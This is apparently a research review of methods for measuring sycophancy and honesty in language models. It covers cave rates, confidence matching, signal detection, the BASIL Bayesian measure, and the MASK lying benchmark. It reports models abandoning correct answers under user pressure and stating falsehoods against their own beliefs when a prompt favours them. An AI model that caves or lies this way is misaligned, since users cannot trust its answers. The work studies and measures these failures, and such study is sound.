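Published counts show the same pattern. In *PARROT*, Celebi, Ezerceli and El Hussieni (2025) put 1,302 multiple-choice questions to 22 models twice, once plainly and once with a supposed expert's confident claim that a wrong option was correct. Each model answered the two versions separately, without access to its first answer, but the counts still give a raw rate and a cave rate for each model. In the following table, an abandoned answer is one that went from right to wrong, whether or not the model chose the expert's option.

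| Model | Correct without the claim | Abandoned with the claim | Raw rate | Cave rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 1,048 | 405 | 31.1% | 38.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 808 | 315 | 24.2% | 39.0% |
| GPT-4 | 939 | 701 | 53.8% | 74.7% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 573 | 534 | 41.0% | 93.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 1,011 | 42 | 3.2% | 4.2% |

DeepSeek-Chat's raw rate is almost 7 points higher than Gemma-3-12B's. The whole gap comes from DeepSeek-Chat knowing more of the answers, since the two models gave up nearly the same fraction of their correct answers. GPT-4 has a higher raw rate than Qwen2.5-1.5B but a lower cave rate, because Qwen2.5-1.5B had few correct answers and gave up almost all of them.

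Between GPT-4 and GPT-4.1, the raw rate fell by 50.6 points. Greater knowledge alone would have raised it by about 2 points, but the lower cave rate reduced it by about 53, so the fall in the raw rate correctly reflected less caving. The correction matters most when two models differ a lot in accuracy and little in caving.

Celebi and colleagues instead rank the models by follow rate, the share of all questions on which the model's answer matches the false claim. GPT-4's follow rate was 80%. About a third of the matching answers came on questions that GPT-4 had already got wrong. On 125 of those questions, it had chosen the same wrong option before it saw any claim, so the claim can't have caused those answers.

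GPT-5, the strongest model in the set, abandoned 10 of 1,201 correct answers, a cave rate of 0.8%. Given sampling error, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.4% to 1.5%. The test could therefore barely measure this tendency in GPT-5, and a successor half or twice as likely to cave would be hard to distinguish from it.

### Lucky guesses

A correct first answer doesn't always mean that the model knew it. Take a model that knows the answers to 40% of a set of four-option questions and guesses the rest. A quarter of its guesses are right by luck, which adds 15%, so it answers 55% correctly and 15/55 = 27% of its correct answers are guesses. If q is the share it knows, the share of guesses among its correct answers is

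(1 − q) / (1 + 3q)

For a model that knows 90%, this comes to under 3%.

If models abandon guesses more easily than answers they know, their cave rate will fall as they learn. If a weaker and a stronger model both abandon 5% of the answers they know and 50% of their lucky guesses, the weaker one could have a cave rate of 17.3% and the stronger one 6.2%, because more of the weaker model's correct answers are guesses. An evaluator would report that caving had dropped by almost two thirds, though the stronger model is no less likely to abandon either kind of answer. Abandoning a guess when someone objects may even be sensible, in which case part of the weaker model's cave rate is not sycophancy.

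Open-ended questions reduce this problem, because a model is much less likely to guess the right answer to a mathematics problem than to guess the right one of four options. But open-ended answers need a grader, and the grader makes mistakes.

### When two models are right about different questions

Even if evaluators could remove every guess, the cave rates of two models would still be based on different questions. A stronger model answers more hard questions correctly, and it may have low confidence in many of those answers.

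In the next example, two models take the same 100-question test. Both abandon 5% of firmly held answers and 50% of weakly held ones, so they have the same propensity. Model A answers 50 questions correctly, and Model B answers those 50 and another 40 correctly.

| | Model A, 50 correct answers | Model B, 90 correct answers | Model B on the 50 shared questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firmly held | 40 | 60 | 48 |
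| Weakly held | 10 | 30 | 2 |
| Expected number abandoned | 2 + 5 = 7 | 3 + 15 = 18 | 2.4 + 1 = 3.4 |
| Cave rate | 14% | 20% | 6.8% |

B seems more sycophantic than A when all their correct answers are counted, because it abandons 20% of its own and A abandons 14%. On the questions both models answer correctly, B seems less sycophantic, abandoning 6.8% of its answers against A's 14%. Both differences come from the models' confidence in their answers. B has high confidence in nearly all the correct answers it shares with A, but low confidence in most of its additional ones.

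Real questions vary widely in how easily a model can be talked out of a correct answer. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) tested 14 models with 21 ways of phrasing a user's claim and found the most sycophancy at the hardest difficulty level. On one question, which asked what sort of creature a water moccasin is, 84.4% of responses switched from right to wrong when the user stated a wrong opinion. If a model learned a batch of such facts, evaluators would have more correct answers to test, and the model would easily abandon many of them.

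### Checking that the model knows the answer

The simplest knowledge screen is to ask each question several times and keep only those that the model always answers correctly. A model that guesses independently each time has a 1 in 64 chance of answering a four-option question correctly three times. For the model that knows 40%, asking three times would cut guesses from 27% of the retained answers to about 2%. The screen works less well if the model tends to pick a particular letter or favors one option for a bad reason, since it would then repeat the same guess.

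Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) used stricter screens in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*. They started with 2,476 four-option questions on science, medicine and engineering, and tested three open models, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

- The model has to choose the correct option when no one has stated an opinion.
- The researchers swap the letter of the correct option with the letter of each wrong option in turn, leaving the texts in place, and the model has to follow the correct text to its new letter all three times.
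- They then swap the texts and leave the letters in place, again once for each wrong option, and the model again has to follow the correct text every time.

A question that passes all seven checks joins the set that the model "demonstrably knows". If a guessing model had an even chance of passing each of the six swaps, it would pass all seven checks on only 1 question in 256. The swaps are good at detecting a model that tends to choose a certain letter, but they miss one that prefers the right text for a wrong reason, because it will still choose that text when the letter changes.

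Chen and colleagues then calculated the share of these known questions on which the user could change the model's answer. When the user objected only with something like "Are you sure?", the share was 38.6% for Llama-3.1-8B, 10.7% for Mistral-7B and 0.8% for Gemma-2-9B. After this much screening, lucky guesses can't explain such large differences. But each model was screened separately and kept its own set of questions, so some of the differences could still come from how confident each model was in the answers that passed.

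When the user instead states a wrong answer, a question counts as flipped if at least one of the three wrong options changes the model's choice. This rule produces higher rates than a single objection would. If each wrong option changed the model's choice 10% of the time, independently of the others, 27% of questions would count as flipped. These rates therefore aren't comparable with the cave rates from Lee's test, where the user objects once.

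Screening requires seven runs per question in this case, and it narrows what the cave rate describes. In the example with models A and B, a perfect screen would keep only firmly held answers and give both models a cave rate of 5%. That comparison is correct, but 15 of the 18 answers that B abandoned were weakly held, and the screen would discard those 15. Someone who wants to know how often users talk B out of a correct answer also needs the unscreened rate of 20%.

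Repeated sampling is also useful after the objection. Gupta and colleagues collected 20 replies to each prompt and recorded the proportion that caved. If a model caves in 20% of its replies to every question, a test that uses only the most likely reply will record no caving. PARROT took one answer per prompt with the randomness turned off, so its counts can miss this kind of caving.

Some answers also change when nobody objects. Evaluators can measure this by repeating the conversation with a neutral second request instead of the objection. If 20% of correct answers change after an objection and 8% after a neutral request, the objection accounts for only 12 percentage points. Current practice is uneven. Among the recent designs described in the literature review of *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), one addresses guessing by conditioning on how much a model's sampled answers disagree, while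 another challenges the model's answer without any pressure-free comparison.

### Comparing models on shared questions

Models can be compared on the same questions by including only those that every model answers correctly at first. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) does this with five models that interpret both images and text. Each model's main sycophancy rate covered a partly different set of questions, so the researchers recalculated the rates on the 126 questions that all five got right. Every model was less sycophantic on this subset, because questions that all the models can answer tend to be easy.

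The subset also depends on which models are compared. Adding one weak model removes every question it fails, which changes the other models' cave rates even though their answers are the same. With 126 questions, a cave rate of 10% has a margin of error of about 5 points, so only a large difference between two generations would show up.

The audit by Gupta and colleagues shows that a few questions can determine whether a result crosses the conventional threshold for statistical significance. In one experiment, they moved an instruction to answer with a single letter out of the user's objection and into the original question, and measured how this changed caving. For Qwen2.5-3B, caving rose by 14.3 points over all 42 questions that it had answered correctly (p = 0.085), and by 19.0 points over the 36 that Qwen3-4B had also answered correctly (p = 0.046). Both figures come from the same Qwen2.5-3B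 replies to the same prompts. On the six questions left out of the second figure, caving must have fallen by about 14 points on average.

Gupta and colleagues rely on the difference between the two models on the same 36 questions, and don't treat the 19.0 points as a confirmed effect. Moving the instruction lowered Qwen3-4B's caving by 7.8 points on those questions, which makes the difference 26.8 points. That difference has a p-value of 0.0059, but it is not significant under their strictest correction, which treats all 41 comparisons in the paper as one family.

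They calculated that difference question by question so that the difficulty of each question cancels out, which is an advantage over subtracting two overall rates. But two models that answer the same question correctly can still differ in how sure they are. The question can be easy for one and nearly a guess for the other, as with models A and B.

### Matching answers by confidence

Matching tries to fix this by comparing answers that the two models held with similar confidence. Evaluators record the model's confidence before the objection, sort its correct answers into bands, and calculate a cave rate for each band. They then average these rates with the same weights for both models. For models A and B, with a weight of 70% on firm answers and 30% on weak ones, the result is

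0.7 × 5% + 0.3 × 50% = 18.5%

for each of them. Different weights would change the 18.5%, but the two models would still come out equal, which is what a measure of propensity should find here. The bands can get small, though. A has only 10 weakly held answers, and if it abandoned 5 of them, the true rate could lie anywhere between about 24% and 76%.

Matching works only if confidence predicts which answers a model will abandon. Lee measured confidence as the probability the model gave to its chosen letter before the objection. The usual measure of how well confidence predicts abandonment is the AUROC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen abandoned answer had lower confidence than a randomly chosen kept one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Lee's values ranged from 0.72 to 0.80 across three models, so confidence was a useful but far from complete predictor.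 Qwen3-4B abandoned 11.3% of the correct answers in which it had at least 90% confidence, not much below its 13.6% for all correct answers. A single band for everything above 90% would therefore leave most of its abandoned answers unexplained.

Other 2026 papers also link lower confidence to more switching, but they differ on how strong the link is. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) found that models switched more often when their original answer was wrong, and interprets this as a sign of low confidence. In *Who Flips?* (2026), models were more likely to change an answer if they had hedged more when they first gave it. *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026), a study of pressure from other speakers in a conversation, found a much weaker link, with a median AUROC of 0.62. Even when models began with a confidence above 0.99, they still flipped 52% to 70% of the time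 with no speaker attached to the wrong answer. That test puts the wrong answer into the prompt, while Lee's user only expresses doubt, so the two may set off different processes. Confidence might help a model keep its answer when a user doubts it, but do little when the model has just read a wrong answer.

Celebi and colleagues conclude in PARROT that models defer most where they are least certain, but their evidence is weaker than they suggest. Some subjects fit the pattern, such as obscure global facts. But GPT-4 followed 94% of the false claims about international law, even though its accuracy there was 85% without them. High accuracy on a subject evidently did not stop GPT-4 from abandoning its answers.

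Evaluators also need a measure of confidence that means the same thing for both models. Token probabilities are not always available. PARROT has no confidence data for GPT-5, GPT-5-mini or Claude Sonnet 4.5, which are among the models most worth comparing. Any model can be asked to state its confidence, but models use the scale differently. In *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026), Gemini gave the top rating to 91% of its answers and Claude to about 55%. Lower ratings predicted that a model would adopt a wrong answer supplied in the prompt, but the link varied. When told to rely on its own knowledge, Claude frequently adopted wrong answers while reporting high confidence. Matching Gemini's top-rated answers with Claude's could group together answers that the two models hold with very different firmness.

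Confidence reported after the objection is not useful for matching. *Geometric Parrots* (2026) tested models on spatial and physical reasoning and recorded their stated confidence before and after pushback. No model's average moved by more than 0.079 on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-5.6 Luna's stated confidence rose by 0.033 in the condition where its adjusted rate of giving in was 61.3 points. Luna's result is also a reason not to read too much into GPT-5's near-perfect score on PARROT, since Luna is a later model from the same company and gave in often on a different kind of question.

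Matching on confidence can also remove part of what evaluators want to measure. Training that rewards agreement might make a model less confident in its correct answers, and so easier to talk out of them. The model would then abandon a larger share of its correct answers overall, while the share within each confidence band stayed the same. An evaluator who looked only at the matched rates would miss the change.

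## Telling good judgement from readiness to yield

The cave rate covers only cases where the user is wrong. It may fall because a model judges objections better, or because it yields less often to all objections, including correct ones. To distinguish these explanations, evaluators also have to test how the model responds to correct objections.

### Two rates instead of one

Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study decisions under uncertainty, combines the results of both tests. The hit rate, H, is the share of correct objections that a model yields to. The false-alarm rate, FA, is the share of wrong objections that it yields to, called the cave rate in a pushback test.

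The theory treats each objection as giving the model some amount of evidence that the user is right. The model yields when this evidence exceeds a threshold. The amounts form one bell curve for wrong objections and another, with a higher average, for correct ones. If the two curves are equally wide,

d' = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −(z(H) + z(FA)) / 2

where z converts a rate into a position on a standard bell curve, so that z(50%) = 0 and z(84%) is about 1. The sensitivity, d', is the distance between the two averages, so a higher value means better discrimination. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the averages. A lower c means readier yielding.

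| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Yields to correct objections (H) | 80% | 95% |
| Yields to wrong objections (FA) | 40% | 20% |
| Sensitivity (d') | 1.09 | 2.49 |
| Criterion (c) | −0.29 | −0.40 |

Model B caves to wrong objections half as often as model A, even though its threshold for yielding is lower. With A's threshold, B would have caved to 17% of wrong objections. B's better discrimination between right and wrong objections therefore explains the whole drop, and its lower threshold adds back about 3 points.

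However, the comparison of thresholds depends on the starting point, and the midpoint from which c is measured moves as d' grows. Measured from the average wrong objection instead, the threshold is 0.25 for A and 0.84 for B, so B requires more evidence before it yields. Dividing c by d' gives −0.27 for A and −0.16 for B, so A yields more readily by this measure too. Comparisons of c are safest between models with similar sensitivity, and evaluators should always report H and FA alongside c.

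A simpler score, which *Wavering Oracles* (2026) calls correction selectivity, is H minus FA. It does not rely on bell curves, but very different models can get the same score. A model with H = 45% and FA = 5% scores 40 points, as does one with H = 95% and FA = 55%. Both also have a d' of 1.52, but c is 0.89 for the first model, which is reluctant, and −0.89 for the second, which is compliant.

### Both rates in real models

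In Lee's pushback test, the longer replies raised Qwen3-4B's cave rate from 8.4% to 13.6%, but they also raised the share of wrong answers it corrected from 12.3% to 43.2%. With that second share as H, c fell from 1.27 to 0.63, meaning the model changed its answers more readily, and d' rose from 0.22 to 0.93, meaning it also got better at changing wrong answers rather than correct ones.

These values are rough because the user in Lee's study only expresses doubt and never suggests an answer. Lee counts any move away from a correct answer as caving, but doesn't count a switch from one wrong answer to another as a correction, even though the model has yielded there too. H therefore also depends on the model's capability to work out the right answer.

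Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026), in *Correction or Manipulation?*, avoid this problem by having the user argue for one particular alternative, which is correct if the model's answer was wrong and incorrect otherwise. A reply counts as yielding only if the model adopts that alternative. The researchers tested seven models, each on questions it had answered consistently, and only the GPT-6 models were good at telling correct challenges from incorrect ones. When the user cited a source that the model could not look up, five models yielded more readily and four discriminated less well. The sources were real when the user was right and fabricated otherwise, so a model that recognised real publications could have used them to discriminate better.

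Basta and colleagues also instructed the models to change an answer only if rechecking it or verifiable evidence supported the change. The instruction mainly affected how readily the models yielded, and it improved discrimination in only one of them. An evaluator who saw only a lower cave rate could mistake this reduced readiness to yield for better judgement.

Training can have the same effect. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* describes training Llama-3.1-8B to keep its correct answers under pressure. On a fact-checking dataset, the model yielded to unsupported objections 32.9 percentage points less often, but it also corrected its errors 49 to 54 points less often when shown real evidence. Lee found a similar trade-off when altering Qwen3-4B's internal activations. The strongest setting cut caving from 6.1% to zero, but it also cut corrections from 13.8% to 1.5%.

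The two rates in the training experiment can't be used to calculate d', because the user who is wrong offers only an opinion, while the correction comes with a reference note. The wording around the note also matters, since all four models in the study corrected fewer errors when the user presented the same note as a personal opinion.

### When stubbornness looks like judgement

The formulas for d' and c assume that the evidence varies equally for correct and wrong objections. No one has established this for yielding, and results from a related task suggest it may not hold. In *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, Cacioli (2026) analysed 168,000 answers to factual questions from three small open models, using the probability a model gave its answer as the evidence that the answer was correct. Estimates of s, the spread of the evidence for incorrect answers divided by the spread for correct ones, ranged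 from 0.52 to 0.84 rather than equalling 1, so the evidence varied more for correct answers.

If s were 0.6 for objections, a model that only became more stubborn would seem to gain judgement. Suppose model A raises its threshold until FA falls from 40% to 5%. With the two curves unchanged, H would fall from 80% to 50%, and d' would rise from 1.09 to 1.65. An alternative measure allows for unequal spreads:

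d_a = √(2/(1 + s²)) · (z(H) − s·z(FA))

It stays at 1.20 throughout. To estimate s, however, evaluators need H and FA at several thresholds, for example from graded confidence ratings.

### Sensitivity and criterion in decisions to act

Dong, Hu and colleagues (October 2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, measured the two quantities separately in 44 open models. They asked each model whether a proposed action was sensible, such as using a humidifier in a very dry room or in a dangerously wet one. A fixed rule scored how much each action would help, from −3 to +3. The researchers then fit a curve to the share of "Yes" answers at each score. The curve's slope measures sensitivity, and the point where it crosses 50% measures the criterion. The study doesn't measure sycophancy, because no user pushes for an answer.

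Sensitivity generally rose with size within a model family. In the Qwen3 family, it rose from 0.34 at 4 billion parameters to 0.58 at 32 billion. Size did not determine the criterion. Two releases of Mistral-Small, each with 24 billion parameters, had criteria of +2.18 and −1.10, so one was reluctant to approve actions and the other too willing. Within families, the criterion drifted toward zero as models grew, but part of this drift came from rising sensitivity, because the crossing point closely follows the criterion divided by the sensitivity (c/d').

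Dong and colleagues also changed the criterion by training. They altered a model's activations to make it more willing to act, then trained an unaltered copy to imitate the altered model's answers. In four models, this moved the criterion toward acting without significantly changing sensitivity. Training on correct answers changed both the criterion and sensitivity.

If yielding to users works similarly, sensitivity would behave like a capability and the criterion more like a propensity. This is only an analogy, and even among decisions to act, the criterion did not carry over well between settings. Across models, its correlation with the criterion on other benchmarks was near zero in three of four cases. Yielding may not carry over well either. In the customer-service test by Basta and colleagues, five of the seven models never changed an account without the required verification, including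 some that readily abandoned correct answers. A criterion from a question-and-answer test is therefore weak evidence about what a model will do when a user presses it to act.

### Comparable questions for both kinds of objection

In a pushback test, a user can correct a model only when it has made a mistake. The hit rate H is therefore measured only on questions the model first answered wrongly, and the false-alarm rate FA only on questions it first answered correctly. The model is usually less sure of its wrong answers, and this alone can produce a positive d'.

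Suppose a model yields to 10% of objections when it holds an answer firmly and 50% when it holds it weakly, whether or not the user is right. It holds 80% of its correct answers firmly, but only 20% of its wrong ones. Then

FA = 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 50% = 18%

H = 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 50% = 42%

and d' is 0.71, although the model has not judged a single objection on its merits. Knowing which of its answers are shaky is useful, but it is a different skill. Basta and colleagues accordingly describe d' as a measure of discrimination on the questions tested, and don't claim that it shows a model recognising a valid correction.

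The questions a model gets wrong can also differ in subject from those it gets right. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026) covers 17,276 conversations with eight models and reports that the kind of task explained far more of the variation in yielding than the model family did. If a model makes most of its mistakes in one subject, d' will partly reflect differences between that subject and the others.

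Strong models also make few mistakes to correct. *CausalT5k* (2026) reports how models changed their answers under pressure on 304 questions about cause and effect. GPT-4 Turbo corrected only 2 of its 6 wrong answers (33.3%). Claude Sonnet 4.5 corrected all 10 of its wrong answers but abandoned 75.2% of its correct ones. GPT-3.5 corrected all 116 of its wrong answers and abandoned 20.7% of its correct ones.

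A rate of 100% has no finite z, so a common adjustment adds half a case to the count and one case to the total. With this adjustment, d' is about 3.4 for GPT-3.5 and 1.5 for the much newer GPT-5.2. GPT-3.5's d' is probably higher because it made different kinds of mistakes, many of them easy to reverse, rather than because it judges objections better.

One remedy is to test opposite claims on the same topic. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (Buchan, 2026) did this with Llama-3-8B, for example by having the user say in one conversation that the Earth is flat and in another that it is round. The model agreed 90% of the time that books are better than films and usually disagreed that films are better than books, so it was expressing a stable preference rather than flattering the user. *SWAY* (2026) similarly uses pairs of prompts that differ only in the direction of the user's stance.

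Buchan also altered the model's activations to reduce sycophancy. Agreement fell by 89% on topics where the model had previously agreed with both sides, but it also fell by 14% on true factual statements, such as that the Earth is round. A test with only false claims would not have shown this second drop.

### Right and wrong suggestions from students

In *Check My Work?*, Arvin (2025) tested right and wrong suggestions on the same questions. Five OpenAI models answered all 14,042 questions in MMLU, first with no suggestion and then with a student's tentative idea. The student either asked about one option, which was right or wrong, or hesitated between two options, with one or neither being right.

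GPT-4.1-nano, the smallest model in its family, answered 68% of questions correctly without a suggestion. Its accuracy rose by up to 14.7 percentage points when the student mentioned the right answer and fell by up to 15 points when the student mentioned only wrong ones. The gap between the best and worst conditions was about 30 points, compared with about 8 for GPT-4o. The table below shows how often each model's answer differed from the one it gave without a suggestion.

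| Model | Changed to an option the student named | Changed to another option | Did not change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.4% | 2.6% | 93.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 6.2% | 1.7% | 92.1% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10.3% | 2.2% | 87.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.8% | 2.1% | 87.2% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 18.8% | 2.8% | 78.4% |

Smaller models followed students' suggestions more often, but differences in accuracy can't fully explain how often a model follows them. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 both answered 84% of questions correctly without a suggestion, yet the newer GPT-4.1 switched to the student's option more often.

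Arvin suggests that more capable models may be better at recognising implausible answers, and so less likely to accept them from a user. In signal detection terms, they would have a higher d' but not necessarily a higher threshold. The study doesn't test this directly, and H and FA can't be calculated from the table because it combines right and wrong suggestions. The supporting evidence on probabilities comes only from GPT-4.1-nano, whose answers changed little when an option was already very likely or very unlikely. Smaller models also had more room to improve. Correct suggestions could add at most 32 points to GPT-4.1-nano's accuracy and 16 to GPT-4o's. All the models had to answer with a single letter, which left them no space to reason about the suggestion.

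### Comparing a change of mind with a rational update

Signal detection needs questions with known answers. *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) offers a method that also works for moral judgements and uncertain forecasts. It starts from the idea that a user's opinion can be evidence, so it may be reasonable for a model to shift its answer somewhat toward that opinion.

The researchers ask a model for several probabilities about an outcome X, such as a negotiation ending in a deal, and a piece of evidence E. They ask how likely X is before the evidence, how likely E would be if X were true, and how likely E would be if X were false. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that the model should assign to X once it learns E:

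P*(X|E) = P(E|X)·P(X) / [P(E|X)·P(X) + P(E|not X)·(1 − P(X))]

If the model's answers are 60%, 50% and 25%, the rational probability is 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.10) = 75%. The researchers compare this with the probability the model states after seeing the evidence, under three conditions: nobody gives an opinion, a named third party believes that X will happen, or the user believes it.

If the model states 80% with no opinion, 82% with a third party's opinion and 90% with the user's, the user's opinion has moved it further than the third party's. BASIL measures each shift in log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the stated probability. The log odds rise by 0.13 with the third party's opinion and by a further 0.68 with the user's. A second score measures the change in the model's distance from the rational 75%. That distance rises from 5 percentage points with no opinion to 15 with the user's.

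Atwell and colleagues applied the method to forecasts of how conversations would end, moral judgements, and judgements of what a culture accepts. They got each probability by asking the model either once or five times with some randomness.

| Model | Third-party shift, asked once | Extra user shift, asked once | Third-party shift, asked five times | Extra user shift, asked five times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
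| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.083 | 0.069 | 0.061 | 0.115 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.323 | 0.075 | 0.480 | 0.079 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 0.183 | 0.201 | 0.210 | 0.163 |
| Mistral (7B) | 0.264 | 0.351 | 0.025 | 0.205 |
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | −0.079 | 0.624 | −0.078 | 0.523 |
| Llama 3.2 (1B) | −0.042 | 1.163 | 0.170 | 0.350 |

The extra user shift was positive and statistically significant for every model. Starting from 50%, a shift of 0.069 moves a probability to about 52%, and a shift of 1.163 moves it to about 76%. GPT-4o-mini moved in response to anyone's opinion, and only slightly more for the user's. Treating the third party as a control assumes that both opinions carry the same information. But a user who knows the situation might deserve more weight than a stranger, so part of the extra shift could be reasonable.

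A model with a low extra user shift can still yield to opinions. After Atwell and colleagues trained the smallest Llama model to give more consistent probabilities, its extra user shift fell from 1.163 to 0.120 when asked once, but its third-party shift rose from −0.042 to 0.657. When asked five times, its total shift toward the user's opinion grew from 0.505 to 0.774. Evaluators therefore need to report the total shift as well.

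The error score is harder to interpret. The paper reports that sycophancy increases error when a model has already moved too far toward X, and usually reduces it when the model has not moved far enough. Much of this is arithmetic, because a push toward X moves a probability that is too high further from the target and one that is too low closer to it, unless it overshoots. The target also excludes the user's opinion, since Bayes' rule is applied only to E, so the score can't establish how much weight the model should have given the user.

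Both scores depend on the model's stated probabilities. When asked once with no opinion present, the models typically stated probabilities 20 to 45 percentage points away from the values implied by their other answers. For many models, this error is larger than the effect of the user's opinion. The results also depend on how the model is asked. The smallest Llama model had by far the largest extra user shift when asked once, but ranked below the 3B Llama model when asked five times. GPT-4o-mini's typical error with no opinion present was about 20 points when it was asked for a probability and 42 when it was asked how often, out of ten attempts, it would call the statement true.

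BASIL also does not check a model's starting probabilities against the facts, so a model can be perfectly consistent and still badly wrong. Atwell and colleagues treat the probabilities as commitments the model makes in its output, and do not assume that they match anything the model represents internally.

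## Comparing what a model says with what it believes

A model can state a falsehood because it lacks the right information, or it can state one that contradicts the answer it normally gives. Suppose two models both write that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon. The first gives that answer whenever anyone asks. The second normally gives the right answer but writes the false one because a tour company's prompt favours it. An accuracy test marks both answers wrong, although more knowledge would help only the first model.

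Accuracy tests mix lies with honest mistakes, so their scores can improve as models learn more, as happened with TruthfulQA. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) aims to measure honesty separately from accuracy. It counts a model as lying if its statement differs from its belief and it intends the receiver to accept the statement, and as inaccurate if its belief differs from the truth. A "belief" here is an answer that the model gives consistently when nothing pushes it to say otherwise.

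### The MASK procedure

MASK stands for Model Alignment between Statements and Knowledge. The researchers published 1,000 of its 1,500 items and kept the other 500 private to detect models that had overfitted to the public ones. Each item centres on a proposition with a checkable answer, and the test has six steps.

1. Give the model a pressure prompt, in which a false statement would serve some goal, and record its reply.
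2. Ask about the same proposition three times in neutral terms. If the proposition has a yes-or-no answer, ask two more questions about related details.
3. Have another language model, the judge, convert each reply into a value of the proposition. A vague reply such as "some people say" gets no value.
4. Take the neutral answers as the model's belief if they agree. If they conflict or the model doesn't know, record "no belief".
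5. Compare the pressured statement with the belief. A match is honest and a mismatch is a lie, while a reply that avoids any clear claim is an evasion.
6. Compare the belief with the truth to measure accuracy.

The pressure prompts come in six types. Three ask the model to invent statistics, write disinformation or continue a draft that contains falsehoods. The other three tempt it to misstate a well-known fact, repeat an earlier falsehood or hide facts contained in its instructions. The researchers skip the belief questions for the last type because the instructions already state the truth.

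The main honesty score is 1 − P(lie), where P(lie) is the share of all items on which the model lies. Evasions and missing beliefs therefore raise the score as much as honest answers do.

### One item, six results

One proposition in MASK is that the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%, which is true because the rate was 11.4%. The pressure prompt might ask for a press statement for an official who wants to claim that poverty has almost disappeared.

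| Neutral answers | Press statement | Honesty | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 5% | Above 5% | Honest | Accurate |
| Above 5% | Not above 5% | Lie | Accurate |
| Not above 5% | Not above 5% | Honest | Inaccurate |
| Not above 5% | Above 5% | Lie | Inaccurate |
| Above 5% | No clear claim | Evasion | Accurate |
| Inconsistent | Any | No belief | No belief |

A fact-checker who saw only the press statement would reject it in both the second and third rows and approve it in the fourth, where it is true but contradicts the model's belief.

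### Scale, accuracy and honesty

Across 27 models, Ren and colleagues found that training compute had a Spearman correlation of 87.3% with accuracy and −59.9% with the honesty score. Larger models had more correct beliefs but were no more likely to state them under pressure.

The negative sign is less informative than it looks, because larger models have consistent beliefs on more items and so have more opportunities to lie. As with raw rates of caving, two models with the same propensity to lie can therefore get different scores. If each lies on half the items where it has a belief, a model with beliefs on 40% of items scores 80% for honesty, and one with beliefs on 90% scores 55%.

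Three models in the published results have almost identical honesty scores but behave very differently. The last column below shows how often each model lied when it had a belief and made a clear statement.

| Model | Accuracy | Honest | Lie | Evasion or no belief | Honesty score | Lies among clear cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 82.2% | 47.6% | 26.6% | 25.8% | 73.4% | 35.8% |
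| Llama 2 70B | 40.6% | 28.3% | 26.7% | 45.0% | 73.3% | 48.5% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 28.8% | 25.7% | 26.9% | 47.4% | 73.1% | 51.1% |

When Ren and colleagues dropped the items on which a model had no belief, the correlation between compute and honesty stayed negative but weakened. The correlation disappeared on a stricter version, in which a model fails an item if it lies in any of ten replies. These results support the claim that scale alone did not make the models more honest, but they are much weaker evidence that scale made them less honest.

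Dropping those items also leaves each model with its own set of questions, as with cave rates. A comparison between generations should therefore also report results on the items where both models have a belief.

Other evidence suggests that MASK does measure a propensity. Ren and colleagues had models choose between outcomes such as returning a lost wallet and falsifying a financial report. Models whose choices favoured honest outcomes more strongly tended to lie less on MASK. Researchers can also change the score without teaching the model any facts. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), altering the activations of Llama-3.3-70B raised its honesty score from 53.6% to between 75.5% and 81.2%, depending on the method.

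### Later results

In July 2025, Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* applied MASK to newer models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had 86.46% accuracy and 68.99% honesty. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 had nearly equal accuracy (84.46% and 85.41%) but honesty scores of 48.71% and 93.53%. A difference in knowledge can't plausibly explain this 45-point gap in honesty. Across the 21 model settings in the lab's table, the rank correlation between accuracy and honesty is only about +0.2.

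Shanghai AI Lab also noted that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was more honest with its extended reasoning turned off (74.24%) and suggested that reasoning may enable more sophisticated deception. The evidence in its table is mixed, because Qwen3-32B was more honest with reasoning on (52.26%) than off (45.27%).

Developers now report their own MASK results. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) defines deception as the rate at which the model lies and measures it with MASK. *Anthropic says Claude Opus 4.7 has a 92% honesty rate, less sycophancy* (2026) reports that Anthropic published a MASK honesty rate for Claude Opus 4.7 and a separate rate for telling users that they are wrong. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* lists a variant called "MASK-Rectified", and the company corrected the MASK results in its *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) five days after publication. Comparing these figures across model generations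 requires knowing which test version and scoring rule produced each one.

### Different scores under the same name

The scoring rule alone can more than double a model's honesty score. Let H, L and N be the shares of all items with an honest answer, a lie and no belief. Researchers have reported at least three measures:

explicit honesty = H

honesty score = 1 − L

normalised honesty = 1 − L / (1 − N)

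Qwen2.5-7B scored 60.09% for honesty in the Shanghai report but only 27.0% in *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (Góral, Winkels and Basart, 2025). The original MASK data explain most of the difference. The model was explicitly honest on 28.9% of items and lied on 39.0%, so its honesty score, the share of items on which it did not lie, was 61.0%. Góral and colleagues apparently counted only explicit honesty, while the Shanghai figure also counts evasions and missing beliefs as honest. The formula printed in the Shanghai report excludes both, but it would give about 43% on the original data, so the lab probably used a different one.

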